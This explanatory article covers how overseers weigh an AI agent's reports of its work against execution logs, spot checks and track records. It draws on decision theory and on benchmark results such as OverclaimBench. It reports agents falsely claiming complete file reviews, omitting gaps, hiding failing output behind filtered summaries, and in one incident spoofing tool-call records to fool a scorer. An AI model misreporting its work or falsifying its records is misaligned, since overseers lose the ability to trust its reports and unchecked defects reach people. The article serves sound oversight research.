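# How overseers weigh an AI system's claims about itself against checkable evidence of its work

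## What AI systems claim and what overseers can check

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to carry out a task over many steps, with access to files, commands and other software. People give these agents long jobs, such as repairing a program or reviewing a large set of documents, and return to a message describing what the agent did. An overseer then has to decide whether to accept the work. The overseer may be a user, a code reviewer, a rater who grades answers for a developer, an auditor or a regulator.

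Overseers can assess an AI system using claims and checkable evidence. Claims are statements by or on behalf of the system about its qualifications, accuracy, confidence, reasoning or completed work. Checkable evidence is anything the overseer can test without taking the system's word for it, such as a file, log, test result, source or proof.

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to review the 40 files of its payments service before a release. The agent replies that it finished the review and found no serious problems. The release manager could consult eight things before she decides.

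| What she could consult | Who or what produced it | Can she check it without trusting the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Title ("senior security reviewer") | The vendor, or whoever wrote the agent's instructions | No; the title is only a label |
| Past scores | The vendor or an outside tester | Only if an independent party ran the test or can repeat it, and the scores concern other tasks |
| Stated confidence ("95% sure") | The agent | Not for one review; over many reviews she can compare confidence with results |
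| Explanation | The agent | In part: if it points to a line of code, she can open that line |
| Work report | The agent | Not from the report alone; she needs the record or the files beside it |
| Execution record | The software around the model | Yes, provided the agent cannot alter it |
| The 40 files | The company's programmers | Yes, at the cost of reading them |
| A fresh test | The manager or a colleague | Yes, for the behaviour the test covers |

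### The execution record and the work report

A language model takes in text and produces text, and it relies on the software around it, which engineers call a scaffold or harness, for actions such as opening a file. The scaffold sends the model the task, a list of tools ("read a file", "run a command") and the format for requesting each one. When the model's output contains a request in that format, the scaffold carries it out, adds the result to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a message without a request, and that message goes to the user.

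An agent's session leaves an execution record and a work report. The execution record is the scaffold's log of the tool calls and their results. The work report is the agent's own account of what it did and achieved, usually its final message. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared the two in several thousand real coding sessions. They justify the comparison on the grounds that the scaffold writes the log as the calls happen, while the report comes from the same process whose behaviour it describes. The log is also much longer, with 59 actions in the median session against four claims in the median report, which partly explains why people read the report.

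An agent's report of its work may not match the log. In one session, the agent reported that all tests passed, but the log contained only file reads and text searches of the test files, with no command that ran a test.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sort the claims in work reports into three kinds, and each needs a different check. "I read all 40 files" is a claim of action, and the release manager can look in the record for the contents of 40 files. "I changed nothing" is a claim of non-action, which she can check by looking for any call that wrote to a file. "There are no serious problems" is a claim about an outcome. No single call corresponds to it, so she would have to find the steps that could have established it and judge whether they were enough.

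Claims that something is absent are especially hard to check. If the agent reports a fault, it can give the manager a line number to look at, but if it reports no faults, there is no single line for the manager to check. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes the same asymmetry in mazes. A highlighted route to the exit proves that a route exists, and anyone can trace it in moments, but one blocked route does not prove that every other route is blocked.

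Suppose the record shows that the agent opened 31 of the 40 files, but the agent wrote that it had reviewed all 40. This is an overclaim, a statement in the work report that the agent's own execution record contradicts. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) used that definition in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* to build a set of file-review tasks much like this one. Applying it doesn't require guessing the agent's intent or knowing whether the review reached the right verdict. They separate overclaims from omissions, where the agent presents its findings without mentioning the gap, and from admissions, where it discloses that it did not cover everything. An omission contains no false sentence, but it may well leave the manager with the same belief as an overclaim would, so Smyth and colleagues count both as misleading.

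Other claims go beyond the record without contradicting it. To cover these, Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, use a wider category, "unfaithful" claims, which includes statements whose scope or certainty exceeds what the records establish. Such a statement may turn out to be true, but the agent had not done the work needed to support it.

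### What each piece of evidence can establish

An execution record is good evidence of what happened but much weaker evidence that the work was sound. Smyth and colleagues count a file as "touched" if a tool's output included even one line unique to that file, a test so lenient that an agent can touch all 40 files and read little of any. Even reading a file in full may not be enough. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model one mathematical proof with a planted error and asked it to sign off, some runs restated the faulty step correctly, certified the proof and reported a line-by-line check. The log of such a run would show that the file had reached the model, but overseers could find the substitution only by comparing the restated step with the file.

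An overseer can also see genuine evidence, such as a passing test, that does not bear on the agent's claim. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a repository and reported "Done". It had taken all of these steps, but it had pushed to the wrong repository, and the change the user wanted updated was still waiting. In another of their cases, an agent reported that a production service was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result came from an older version of the code.

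Another complication is that the agent chooses the commands that fill the log, even though it does not write the log itself. One agent in the same study ran a code checker and filtered the output to show only the summary line, which showed how many files had been checked and that no fixes had been applied. The agent reported "All clean", but the same summary line can appear alongside errors, and a later check found a formatting error.

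An AI system can also tamper with its records. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into the 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the agents expected the scorer to inspect their records and tried out ways of falsifying them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of spoofed tool calls. The "yes" beside the execution record in the table therefore depends on who can write to the log, which is an engineering matter the overseer can ask about.

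### Why training can reward the appearance of success

Developers train language models partly on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers adjust the first model towards outputs that the second scores highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse in this procedure: whether an output is correct, whether a human evaluator with limited time approves of it, and how highly the second model scores it. Training raises the second model's score, but it raises correctness only to the extent that the three quantities are correlated.

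The researchers tested this on questions about long passages, giving evaluators three minutes to judge each answer, and on programming problems, giving them ten. After training, human approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, while correctness barely changed. On the reading task, with a reward tailored to it, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% after. The programming result is more instructive for overseers who rely on tests. Evaluators in a pilot had typically tried two or three simple test cases, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. The model learned to write partly incorrect programs that still passed the tests evaluators devised. The models were small by present standards, and the experiment is best read as a demonstration of how this can happen, since it doesn't measure how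 often it happens in current systems.

Automated approval has the same weakness. Yang and colleagues describe the case of Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model trained to predict the output of software tools began adding assurances of success to its predictions. The language model grading the predictions gave them higher scores, although they were no more accurate.

The argument for agents is that on an easy task, a grader who rewards reported completion also rewards actual completion, because the two coincide. As tasks grow longer and duller, the work takes more effort, but reporting it done takes no more than before. A grader who sees only the final message will give the same mark to an agent that reviewed 31 files as to one that reviewed 40 if both report 40, and may mark down an agent that admits to 31. Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways this could produce overclaims, neither of which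 they tested. The agent may have learned to satisfy a grader who could not tell the difference. Or it may never have met a case in training where reported and actual completion differed, and so may have learned to pursue reported completion. They note that OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model about its own actions to graders that had rewarded successful-looking attempts.

Ryan Greenblatt reached a similar view from experience in Redwood Research's April 2026 essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking" and expects that it comes mainly from how developers grade tasks that are hard to check. His evidence is his own use of two Anthropic models, mostly on very difficult tasks, and he grants that ordinary use would show less of it. He also doubts that the models intend to deceive. The argument from training doesn't require such intent,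 only that reports that look complete earned higher marks.

### Overreliance, underreliance and appropriate reliance

Research on automation has long divided overseers' mistakes into two kinds, which Parasuraman and Riley called misuse and disuse in 1997, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). The current terms are overreliance, which is accepting a wrong AI output, and underreliance, which is rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance is accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) quotes a definition that emphasizes the person's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

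Experimenters often measure reliance on AI advice by asking people for a decision before and after they see the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes. A person who is initially right and receives wrong advice either keeps their answer (correct self-reliance) or adopts the advice (overreliance). A person who is initially wrong and receives right advice either adopts it (correct AI reliance) or does not (incorrect self-reliance). This method requires a first decision, which the release manager has not made because she delegated the review to avoid reading the files herself. Applying results from such experiments to her situation therefore requires some care.

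Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to case-by-case scoring on other grounds. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of following the AI when the two disagree:

γ = Pr[final decision = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's answer]

They then compare it with the level of reliance of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and maximises the expected payoff. A person over-relies if her level is above the ideal and under-relies if it is below.

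The same person can over-rely on an AI by one of the two definitions and under-rely by the other. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, the AI is right on 70 of them, and nothing available to the person distinguishes those 70 from the rest. The best policy is to follow the AI every time, which gives 70 correct decisions. Someone who follows it in 90 cases picked at random can expect to accept 63 right answers and 27 wrong ones, and to reject 7 right answers and 3 wrong ones, which gives 66 correct decisions. Scored case by case, 27 of her 34 errors are overreliance. By the definition of Guo and colleagues, however, she under-relies, and making her more sceptical of the AI would lower her score further.

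Their framework also separates two sources of loss. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases, and it can occur even when a person's overall rate of following the AI is ideal. The release manager could correct her reliance loss with a better estimate of how often such reviews are right. To correct discrimination loss, she needs something that differs between a good review and a bad one, and the sentence "no serious problems" may appear in both.

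### Being right and having good grounds

Suppose the payments service has no serious problems. One manager accepts the report after comparing it with the execution record, opening the riskiest files and running a test. Another accepts it because it is fluent, well laid out and confident. Both accepted a correct output, so a study that scores outcomes would credit both with appropriate reliance. In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) argue that such scoring ignores a person's grounds for relying on the output. They call reliance warranted when those grounds are adequate, and cite earlier research in which users took fluent and confident presentation as a sign of credibility whether or not the content deserved it.

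A manager may also check a review carefully and have good grounds for accepting it, only for it to prove wrong because of a fault in a condition that no reasonable test would have covered. Her decision would still count as overreliance under an outcome score. Fok and Weld draw a related distinction between outcome-graded reliance, which judges how a decision turned out, and strategy-graded reliance, which judges the policy behind it. The two grades should tend to converge over many decisions, because a manager who judges reviews by their fluency cannot notice the review in which the agent skipped nine files. They can differ in a single case, or in an experiment where the AI is nearly always right.

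What counts as adequate grounds is less settled. Karnatak and colleagues require, among other things, that the user can trace a claim to its evidence, inspect how the system selected that evidence, and contest the result. This is a normative standard, and they have not turned it into a way to measure systems. Fok and Weld make a stronger empirical claim, that an explanation helps a person make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) disputes this, arguing that an explanation can be useful because it correlates with the truth, even if it doesn't reveal the truth directly. If an agent's explanations tended to be vaguer when its reviews were poor, a manager who had learned the pattern could use it to spot poor reviews without opening a file. But she would need to have learned it from reviews whose results somebody had checked,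 and the pattern would hold only as long as the agent's training preserved it.

Whether the release manager should sign off therefore depends on how often claims like the agent's are true, how overseers in practice weigh such claims alongside the evidence or instead of it, and what leads overseers to use the evidence when it is available.

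## What theory says a claim is worth

A claim matters to the release manager only if it should change her estimate of the work. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives, gives the size of the change. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a probability of 75%. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the statement is true than if it is false.

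Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent always opens all 40 files. Of every 100 reviews, 60 are complete, and in the other 40 the agent skims eight files and misses whatever is in them. Before the manager reads the report, the odds of a complete review are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. The agent writes "I reviewed all 40 files" after every complete review and after 30 of the 40 incomplete ones, and admits the gap after the other ten. The sentence is therefore 1.33 times as likely after a complete review as after an incomplete one (100% against 75%), so reading it raises the odds to 2 to 1 and the manager's estimate that the review was complete from 60% to 67%.

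Now suppose the agent never admits a gap. It writes the same sentence after all 100 reviews, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her estimate should stay at 60%, however firm the wording. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls such a signal neutral because it is equally probable whatever the truth, and so doesn't change any starting belief. Asking "are you sure?" adds nothing if a careless agent would say yes as readily as a careful one. Checkable evidence can be neutral too, like the execution record, which shows 40 opened files in both cases.

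The ten admissions account for the difference between the two cases. An admission shows that the review was incomplete, since the agent never makes one after a complete review. The claim "I reviewed all 40 files" has modest value as evidence because an agent that had skipped files might have admitted it. If training taught the agent to stop admitting gaps, its reports of completion would lose that value, even the true ones.

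### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a message that the sender loses nothing by sending and the receiver cannot check. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows some quantity and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. The two prefer somewhat different actions. In equilibrium, when each side is doing the best it can given the other's behaviour, the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the quantity falls in. The more similar the two sides' preferences, the more informative the message can be.

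A simple example shows why precise reports break down. Suppose the share of files properly reviewed is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the agent wants the manager to believe a figure 0.1 above the truth. If she takes its figures at face value, it adds 0.1. If she learns to subtract 0.1, it adds 0.2, and so on. A coarse report can still be informative. Suppose the agent can say only "weak" or "good", with a cut-off at *a*. She reads "weak" as the middle of the lower range, *a*/2, and "good" as the middle of the upper range, (1 + *a*)/2. At the cut-off the agent must have no reason to prefer either word, so the belief it wants, *a* + 0.1, must be halfway between the two readings. That gives *a* = 0.3, so "good" covers everything from 30% to 100%, and the manager should read it as 65%. If the agent wants her to overestimate by 0.25 or more, the cut-off falls to zero and the report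 carries no information.

A language model can make one claim as easily as another, so that assumption holds. It is less clear that a model will play the equilibrium strategy. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) used the design from *Strategic Information Transmission*, putting eight language models in the sender's role and logging 39,569 calls. Without guidance, the models announced the true value plus their bias. A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the truth, so this exaggeration does her no harm. When the researchers told the models how many ranges the equilibrium had, those built for step-by-step reasoning could work out the exact ranges, but using them left the sender worse off in 29 of 32 conditions.

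A manager can correct an exaggerated claim by subtracting from it only if different truths produce different claims. If an agent reports 36 files after reviewing 32, and 40 after reviewing 36, the manager could learn to subtract four. If the agent reports "all 40" in both cases, no discount can recover the difference. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, finds that claims are also inflated in an intermediate case, where the speaker can lie but is worse off for doing so, as a model might be after training that penalises false statements.

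*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) uses a two-period model to show that reputation does not guarantee honest reports from an agent. The agent privately knows whether a task is easy or hard for it and reports high or low confidence. A user then delegates the task or does it herself, and she sees how well the agent performs only if she delegates. Some agents are honest, while others want only the fee. Honest reporting by the fee-seeking agents is not an equilibrium. If the user believed that high confidence always meant an easy task, she would put a failure down to bad luck, so a fee-seeking agent could report high confidence on a hard task without harming its reputation.

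Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's role and told the model its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 98.3% of the easy tasks and 56.0% of the hard ones, so a high report had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.8 in favor of the task being easy. A low report was about 26 times as probable on a hard task as on an easy one, so, as in the invented example, it carried far more information than a high one.

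The pattern held on real mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own chances of being right. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 9.6 percentage points outside the game and by 19.2 points inside it. Among answers given with at least 90% confidence, accuracy was 86.8% outside and 74.0% inside. These results come from one model in a game that rewarded it for being chosen, so they are weak evidence about ordinary use. But they do show that a model may not report its chances accurately even when it knows them.

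### Costly signals

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, explained how a signal can be informative even when the sender wants to impress. In his example, an employer cannot tell apart two groups of workers, one worth 1 to the employer and the other worth 2. Education adds nothing to their output, but *y* units cost the less productive group *y* and the more productive group only *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units and 1 to everyone else.

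A less productive worker gets 1 if he skips education and 2 − *y*\* if he acquires it, so he skips it if *y*\* is above 1. A more productive worker gets 2 − *y*\*/2 from acquiring it, which beats 1 if *y*\* is below 2. For any threshold between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers acquire education, and the employer's belief proves correct. This result depends on the difference in cost, because if education cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

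A polished, detailed report from a language model fails this condition because the polish takes about the same effort whether or not the underlying work was sound. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) applies this reasoning directly to AI systems. They can produce both good work and convincing imitations of it, so the task of telling them apart shifts to the user.

Online labour markets offer evidence of what happens when writing becomes easier. Tailoring a cover letter to a job post used to take some effort, though not much. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) reports that before language models, more than three quarters of the applications with usable timings took under two minutes, including reading the post, writing and submitting. In applications written with the platform's AI tool, more effort was no longer associated with a stronger signal. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in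 *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that after a large platform introduced a cover-letter tool, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%. The fall was larger among experienced employers, and employers turned to applicants' work histories instead. The parallel with AI agents is loose, since these applicants were people with careers at stake, but the employers' response matches the theory's recommendation for when a signal stops separating good from bad.

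Some outputs still meet Spence's condition. It is hard to produce a formal proof that a proof-checking program accepts without having proved the result. For the payments review, the manager could plant a few known faults in a copy of the files. An agent that already reads closely will report most of them without extra effort, while one that skims would have to read closely to do as well.

### Disclosure and silence

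Milgrom models a salesman with several pieces of data about his product and a buyer who decides how much to buy. The salesman can withhold data and be as vague as he likes, but whatever he reports must be true, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or because the law punishes false advertising. Milgrom shows that in equilibrium the salesman conceals nothing relevant to the purchase, and he credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

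The salesman can always disclose everything, so he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion than the full facts would. The buyer's opinion is therefore never too low. If the buyer understands the salesman's habits, his opinion is also right on average, so it must be right every time. When the salesman leaves anything out, the buyer assumes the worst that is consistent with what he has heard, and this extreme scepticism sustains the outcome.

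This argument holds only if disclosure is free and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something. If the salesman might have no data, he can hide bad news by staying silent, because the buyer can't tell whether he has anything to disclose.

An agent's free text violates the central assumption, since a model can write that the tests passed when it ran none. An execution record that the agent cannot alter restores it. If the manager knows that the agent ran the tests and that attaching the output takes no effort, a report that says "tests passed" without the output should lower her estimate. The inference is weaker if nobody asked for the output, because a model may leave it out for no reason. She can rule out that explanation by requiring the output. Hila recommends such constraints for high-stakes work, including output formats that include the supporting evidence.

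Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst he has seen. Work reports fit this version well because they mention only a small part of what the agent did. If training has pushed an agent towards pleasing reports, the manager should assume that the steps it left out were no more reassuring than the steps it mentioned.

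### Paying to verify

In Robert Townsend's 1979 model of costly state verification, a borrower sees what a project earned, but the lender must pay for an audit to see it. If the repayment varied among reports that the lender never audits, the borrower would always make the report with the smallest repayment. The repayment must therefore be the same for all of those reports, and the lender audits only when the borrower reports earning too little to pay it. This arrangement resembles ordinary debt, with bankruptcy as the audit.

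The lender audits claims of poverty, because those are the reports a dishonest borrower would want to make. An agent trained on approval gains by reporting success, so the manager can usually accept an admitted gap without checking it and should focus her checks on reports of completion.

Townsend's borrower also has money to lose, so the prospect of an audit changes what he reports. An agent pays no fine at the end of a session, so within a single job the manager should count on a check to detect bad work, not to prevent it. Checks can still influence an agent's behaviour indirectly, if developers use the results in training or customers leave a vendor whose agents fail the checks.

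The problem remains when another model does the checking. *Verification Required* (2026) set language-model agents against each other in tournaments that mixed checkable and uncheckable claims, where verifying a claim had a cost. The agents took credibility into account but fell well short of the best available strategy, and those that were better at sending persuasive messages tended to be worse at judging them.

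### Spot checks

In the running example, 90 of every 100 reports announce a complete review, too many for the manager to repeat in full. She can instead pick files at random, read them herself and compare what she finds with the agent's notes. If a share *f* of the claimed work was not done, each check misses the gap with probability 1 − *f*, and all *k* checks miss it with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*. So:

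chance of finding a gap ≈ 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

With *f* at 20%, five checks have a 67% chance of finding a gap, and ten have an 89% chance. The formula slightly underestimates these chances for a small job, because she won't pick the same file twice. With eight skimmed files among 40, the exact figures are 69% and 92%.

The formula does not include the size of the job, so fourteen random checks give a 95% chance of catching a 20% gap whether the job has 400 files or 40,000. Smaller gaps need many more checks. The same assurance takes 59 checks for a 5% gap and 299 for a 1% gap. If the manager is mainly worried about one disastrous line in one file, spot checks will probably miss it.

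Bayes' rule also applies to clean checks. If she raises no false alarms, a complete review always passes, while a review with a 20% gap passes five checks with probability 33%. Five clean checks therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 3, compared with 1.33 for the agent's own statement. They raise the odds that the review is complete from 2:1 to 6:1, or 86%. Ten clean checks have a ratio of about 9 and raise the probability to 95%.

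These figures depend on the manager choosing files that the agent cannot predict. If she always opens the first five, an agent that reads the first 32 carefully and skims the rest will pass every time. She must also recognize a skimmed file when she opens one. If she does so only half the time, *f* effectively falls from 20% to 10%, and ten checks catch the skimming 65% of the time.

### Track records

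Employers who stopped trusting cover letters looked at work histories, and the manager can look at the agent's. Suppose it has completed *n* independent jobs without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 30 reviews with no failures, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 10%, and after 300, about 1%. To support a claim of "95% accurate" at this level of confidence, a vendor needs about 60 trials with no failures.

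Only jobs whose results somebody checked count towards *n*. If a company has accepted 300 reviews and checked ten of them closely, its record supports a bound of roughly 3/10, even if nobody has complained.

Selective reporting can make the bound worthless. An agent that fails 10% of the time has about a 4% chance of passing 30 trials without a failure. But if its vendor runs 20 separate batches of 30, there is a 58% chance that at least one batch has no failures, and the vendor can publish only that one. The manager would need to know how many batches the vendor ran, which can't be inferred from the score.

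The bound also assumes that the next job resembles the earlier ones. A record of building small websites is weak evidence of how an agent will handle payment systems, and a new version of the model is in effect a different worker, so the old version's record may not apply to it. In Arghal and colleagues' model, an agent whose reputation would survive a failure bluffs on every hard task, because the user will forgive it. A good record is therefore evidence of ability, but it may also make the agent's next confident claim less informative.

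### When a check is worth its cost

An obvious objection is that a manager who checks everything might as well have done the review herself. Whether it holds depends on four quantities. Let *q* be the probability that the work is bad given everything she knows so far, *d* the probability that the check exposes bad work, *L* the loss she avoids by finding out now instead of after the release, and *C* the cost of the check. If she would otherwise accept the work, the check is worth its cost when:

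*q* × *d* × *L* > *C*

If the check sometimes flags good work as bad, she should subtract the expected loss due to those false alarms from the left side. If no result would change her decision, the check has no value for this job, however little effort it takes.

Suppose that reading a file properly takes her 15 minutes and that discovering an incomplete review before release saves 20 hours of repairs on average. Re-reading every file would take ten hours. After the agent's report, the chance of an incomplete review is one in three, so re-reading them all would save an expected 6.7 hours of repairs and isn't worth doing. Five spot checks take an hour and a quarter, and she can decide after each batch whether to go on.

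| Evidence so far | Chance the review is incomplete | Expected hours saved by five more checks | Cost in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | 33% | 4.5 | 1.25 |
| Report and five clean checks | 14% | 1.9 | 1.25 |
| Report and ten clean checks | 5% | 0.7 | 1.25 |

She should read ten files, and read more only if one of them reveals a gap. On these numbers, checking everything defeats the purpose of delegating, but accepting the report unchecked is also a mistake.

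The objection is stronger when the stakes are high. If an incomplete review would waste 200 hours instead of 20, then even after ten clean checks, reading the remaining 30 files takes 7.5 hours and saves an expected ten. She therefore reads all 40, and the agent saves her time only if its notes make the reading faster. Delegating such work makes sense only if verifying the result takes less work than producing it, which is true of a formal proof but not of a report of no serious problems.

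Sometimes she must choose between delegating without a check and doing the work herself. Arghal and colleagues give a rule for that case. If success is worth *r*, her own effort costs *e* and always succeeds, and the agent costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, then delegating yields *rp* − *c* and doing it herself yields *r* − *e*. Delegation is better when:

*p* > 1 − (*e* − *c*)/*r*

With *r* = 100, *e* = 30 and *c* = 5, the agent needs a 75% chance of success. In their model, a failure only leaves the work undone. If a failure also causes damage of 400, replacing *r* with *r* + 400 in the calculation raises the threshold to 95%. A vendor's claim of "90% accurate", if true, would therefore justify delegation in the first case but not in the second.

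The rule for checking counts only losses that fall on the person deciding. If customers bear most of the damage from a faulty payments service, the manager's own *L* is small and she will check less than they want. In a theoretical argument, Hila describes a collective version of this problem, in which each user saves time by accepting AI output unchecked while shared standards of evidence decline. Hila models this as a prisoner's dilemma, where individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off, and suggests communication among users and institutional rules as remedies.

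Both rules also require an estimate of how often the agent's work is bad. Hila expects users who care most about volume to keep trusting the system because they rarely look for errors and so discover them late. A manager in that position will underestimate *q* and conclude that checking isn't worth the trouble. An occasional random check can therefore be worth more than its value for that one job, because the result also improves her estimate of *q* for later jobs like it.

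## How often agents' work reports match their records

The release manager's calculation depends on two rates: how often a review is incomplete, and how often the report on an incomplete review hides that fact. Smyth and colleagues measured both with their file-review tasks, OverclaimBench.

### Reviews the agents could have finished

In each of OverclaimBench's five tasks, an agent has to write a one-page brief on a large set of files. The tasks are to audit the security of a billing service (100 files), review the configuration of a cloud infrastructure (100), decide whether a payments service is ready for release (221), vet mathematical proofs before sign-off (240), and plan a software team's next few weeks from its backlog (519).

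Nothing prevents the agents from finishing, since the tools work and no file is missing. For the eight proprietary models, the researchers also confirmed that every set of files fits within the amount of text the model can take in at once. The agents are also told to explain how they scoped their review, so they have an obvious place to admit a gap.

The researchers ran twelve models 20 times on each task. The eight proprietary models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, ran in their vendors' own command-line programs, as they would for a customer. The other four, open-weight models whose trained parameters anyone can download, ran in Anthropic's program. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

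A program checked each log, using the lenient one-line test, and counted the run as complete if the agent had touched every file. For the other runs, an automated judge, Claude Opus 4.8, read the agent's report and the list of untouched files, then labelled the report an overclaim, an omission or an admission. The judge assessed only how the report described the work, since the program had already used the log to establish what the agent did. The researchers had the judge label each incomplete run eight times, and all eight labels agreed in 91.1% of cases, though repetition would not reveal a mistake the judge makes every time. Most of the disagreements were between overclaim and omission, both of which count as misleading.

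The agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%. In 409 of those runs the agent claimed a complete review in its report, in 213 it did not mention the omission, and in 152 it admitted it. Therefore, 80.4% of the reports on incomplete reviews were misleading.

Some reports greatly overstated how much the agent had read. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported reading all 240 in full. In another, Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of the 221 files in the release check and reported reading every one, "not a sample". One of the 46 files it skipped contained a serious defect that its report didn't mention. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed to have read everything about as often as those that had read nearly all of it, so rounding up almost finished work doesn't explain all the false claims.

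Some omissions were subtler. GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true. But compiling a file doesn't show the model its contents, and the report didn't mention that the model had opened only 136 of the modules.

| Model | Complete runs | Incomplete runs: overclaim | Incomplete runs: omission | Incomplete runs: admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
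| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two tasks) | 0% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
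| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 74% | 9% | 18% |

Grok-4.6 reported the gap in only about a quarter of its incomplete reviews, although it would rank far ahead on overclaims alone. Claude Opus 5 reported gaps most often, but still in fewer than half of its incomplete runs. The figures can also vary with the company hosting the model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash missed 61% of the planted defects when one company hosted it and 42% when another did.

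### What the false claims concealed

The researchers planted one to four serious defects in each task. They checked beforehand that a model given only the relevant files would report each defect, and would report nothing once they repaired the defect. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the planted defects, agents that did not mention that their review was incomplete missed 42.0%, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%.

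Agents that admitted a gap in their reading missed the largest share of defects, 76.8%, so false claims don't explain the misses. Unread evidence mostly does, since agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and 1.8% of the others. False claims matter because they would lead the user to believe that somebody had checked the unread files, whereas after an admission she would know that defects may remain there.

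The ratio of 1.8 also combines tasks of unequal difficulty. For example, admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were harder to find. So the ratio describes these runs but doesn't isolate the effect of leaving files unread.

Even a true claim of completeness gives limited assurance. Agents missed about a third of the defects in runs that counted as complete, and in 17.8% of those runs they had read less than half the lines.

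### Requiring subagents

Many agent programs can hand parts of a job to subagents, which are further runs of a model that each do one part and report back. This could help with a long review because no single agent has to read everything. Smyth and colleagues tested this in 1,200 additional runs with six Claude and GPT models, varying only whether an instruction required or prohibited subagents.

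Requiring them raised the share of complete reviews from 43% to 67.5% and the share of planted defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. But among the reviews that remained incomplete, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

The first effect outweighs the second for an overseer. With subagents, misleading reports fell from 276 to 183 out of 600, because far fewer reviews had gaps. If complete reviews never admit a gap, a report that admits none describes a complete review in 258 of 534 cases (48%) without subagents and 405 of 588 (69%) with them. Almost all of that improvement comes from better work. Seeing no admission raises the manager's estimate that the review is complete by five percentage points without subagents and by about one with them.

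A main agent may also pass on its subagents' reports without checking them. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Claude Opus 5 that the model can do this. The experiment didn't establish whether this was why admissions became rarer.

### What a claim of completeness is worth

The OverclaimBench totals can replace the invented numbers used earlier with Bayes' rule. Of the 1,140 runs, 366 were complete, so the chance of a complete review before anyone reads the report is 32%. Suppose that all 366 of those reports claimed completeness. Together with the 409 overclaims, that makes 775 such claims, of which 366 are true:

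366 / (366 + 409) = 47%

The claim appears in every complete run and in 52.8% of the incomplete ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. A reader who sees the claim should still think it slightly more likely than not that the agent skipped at least one file.

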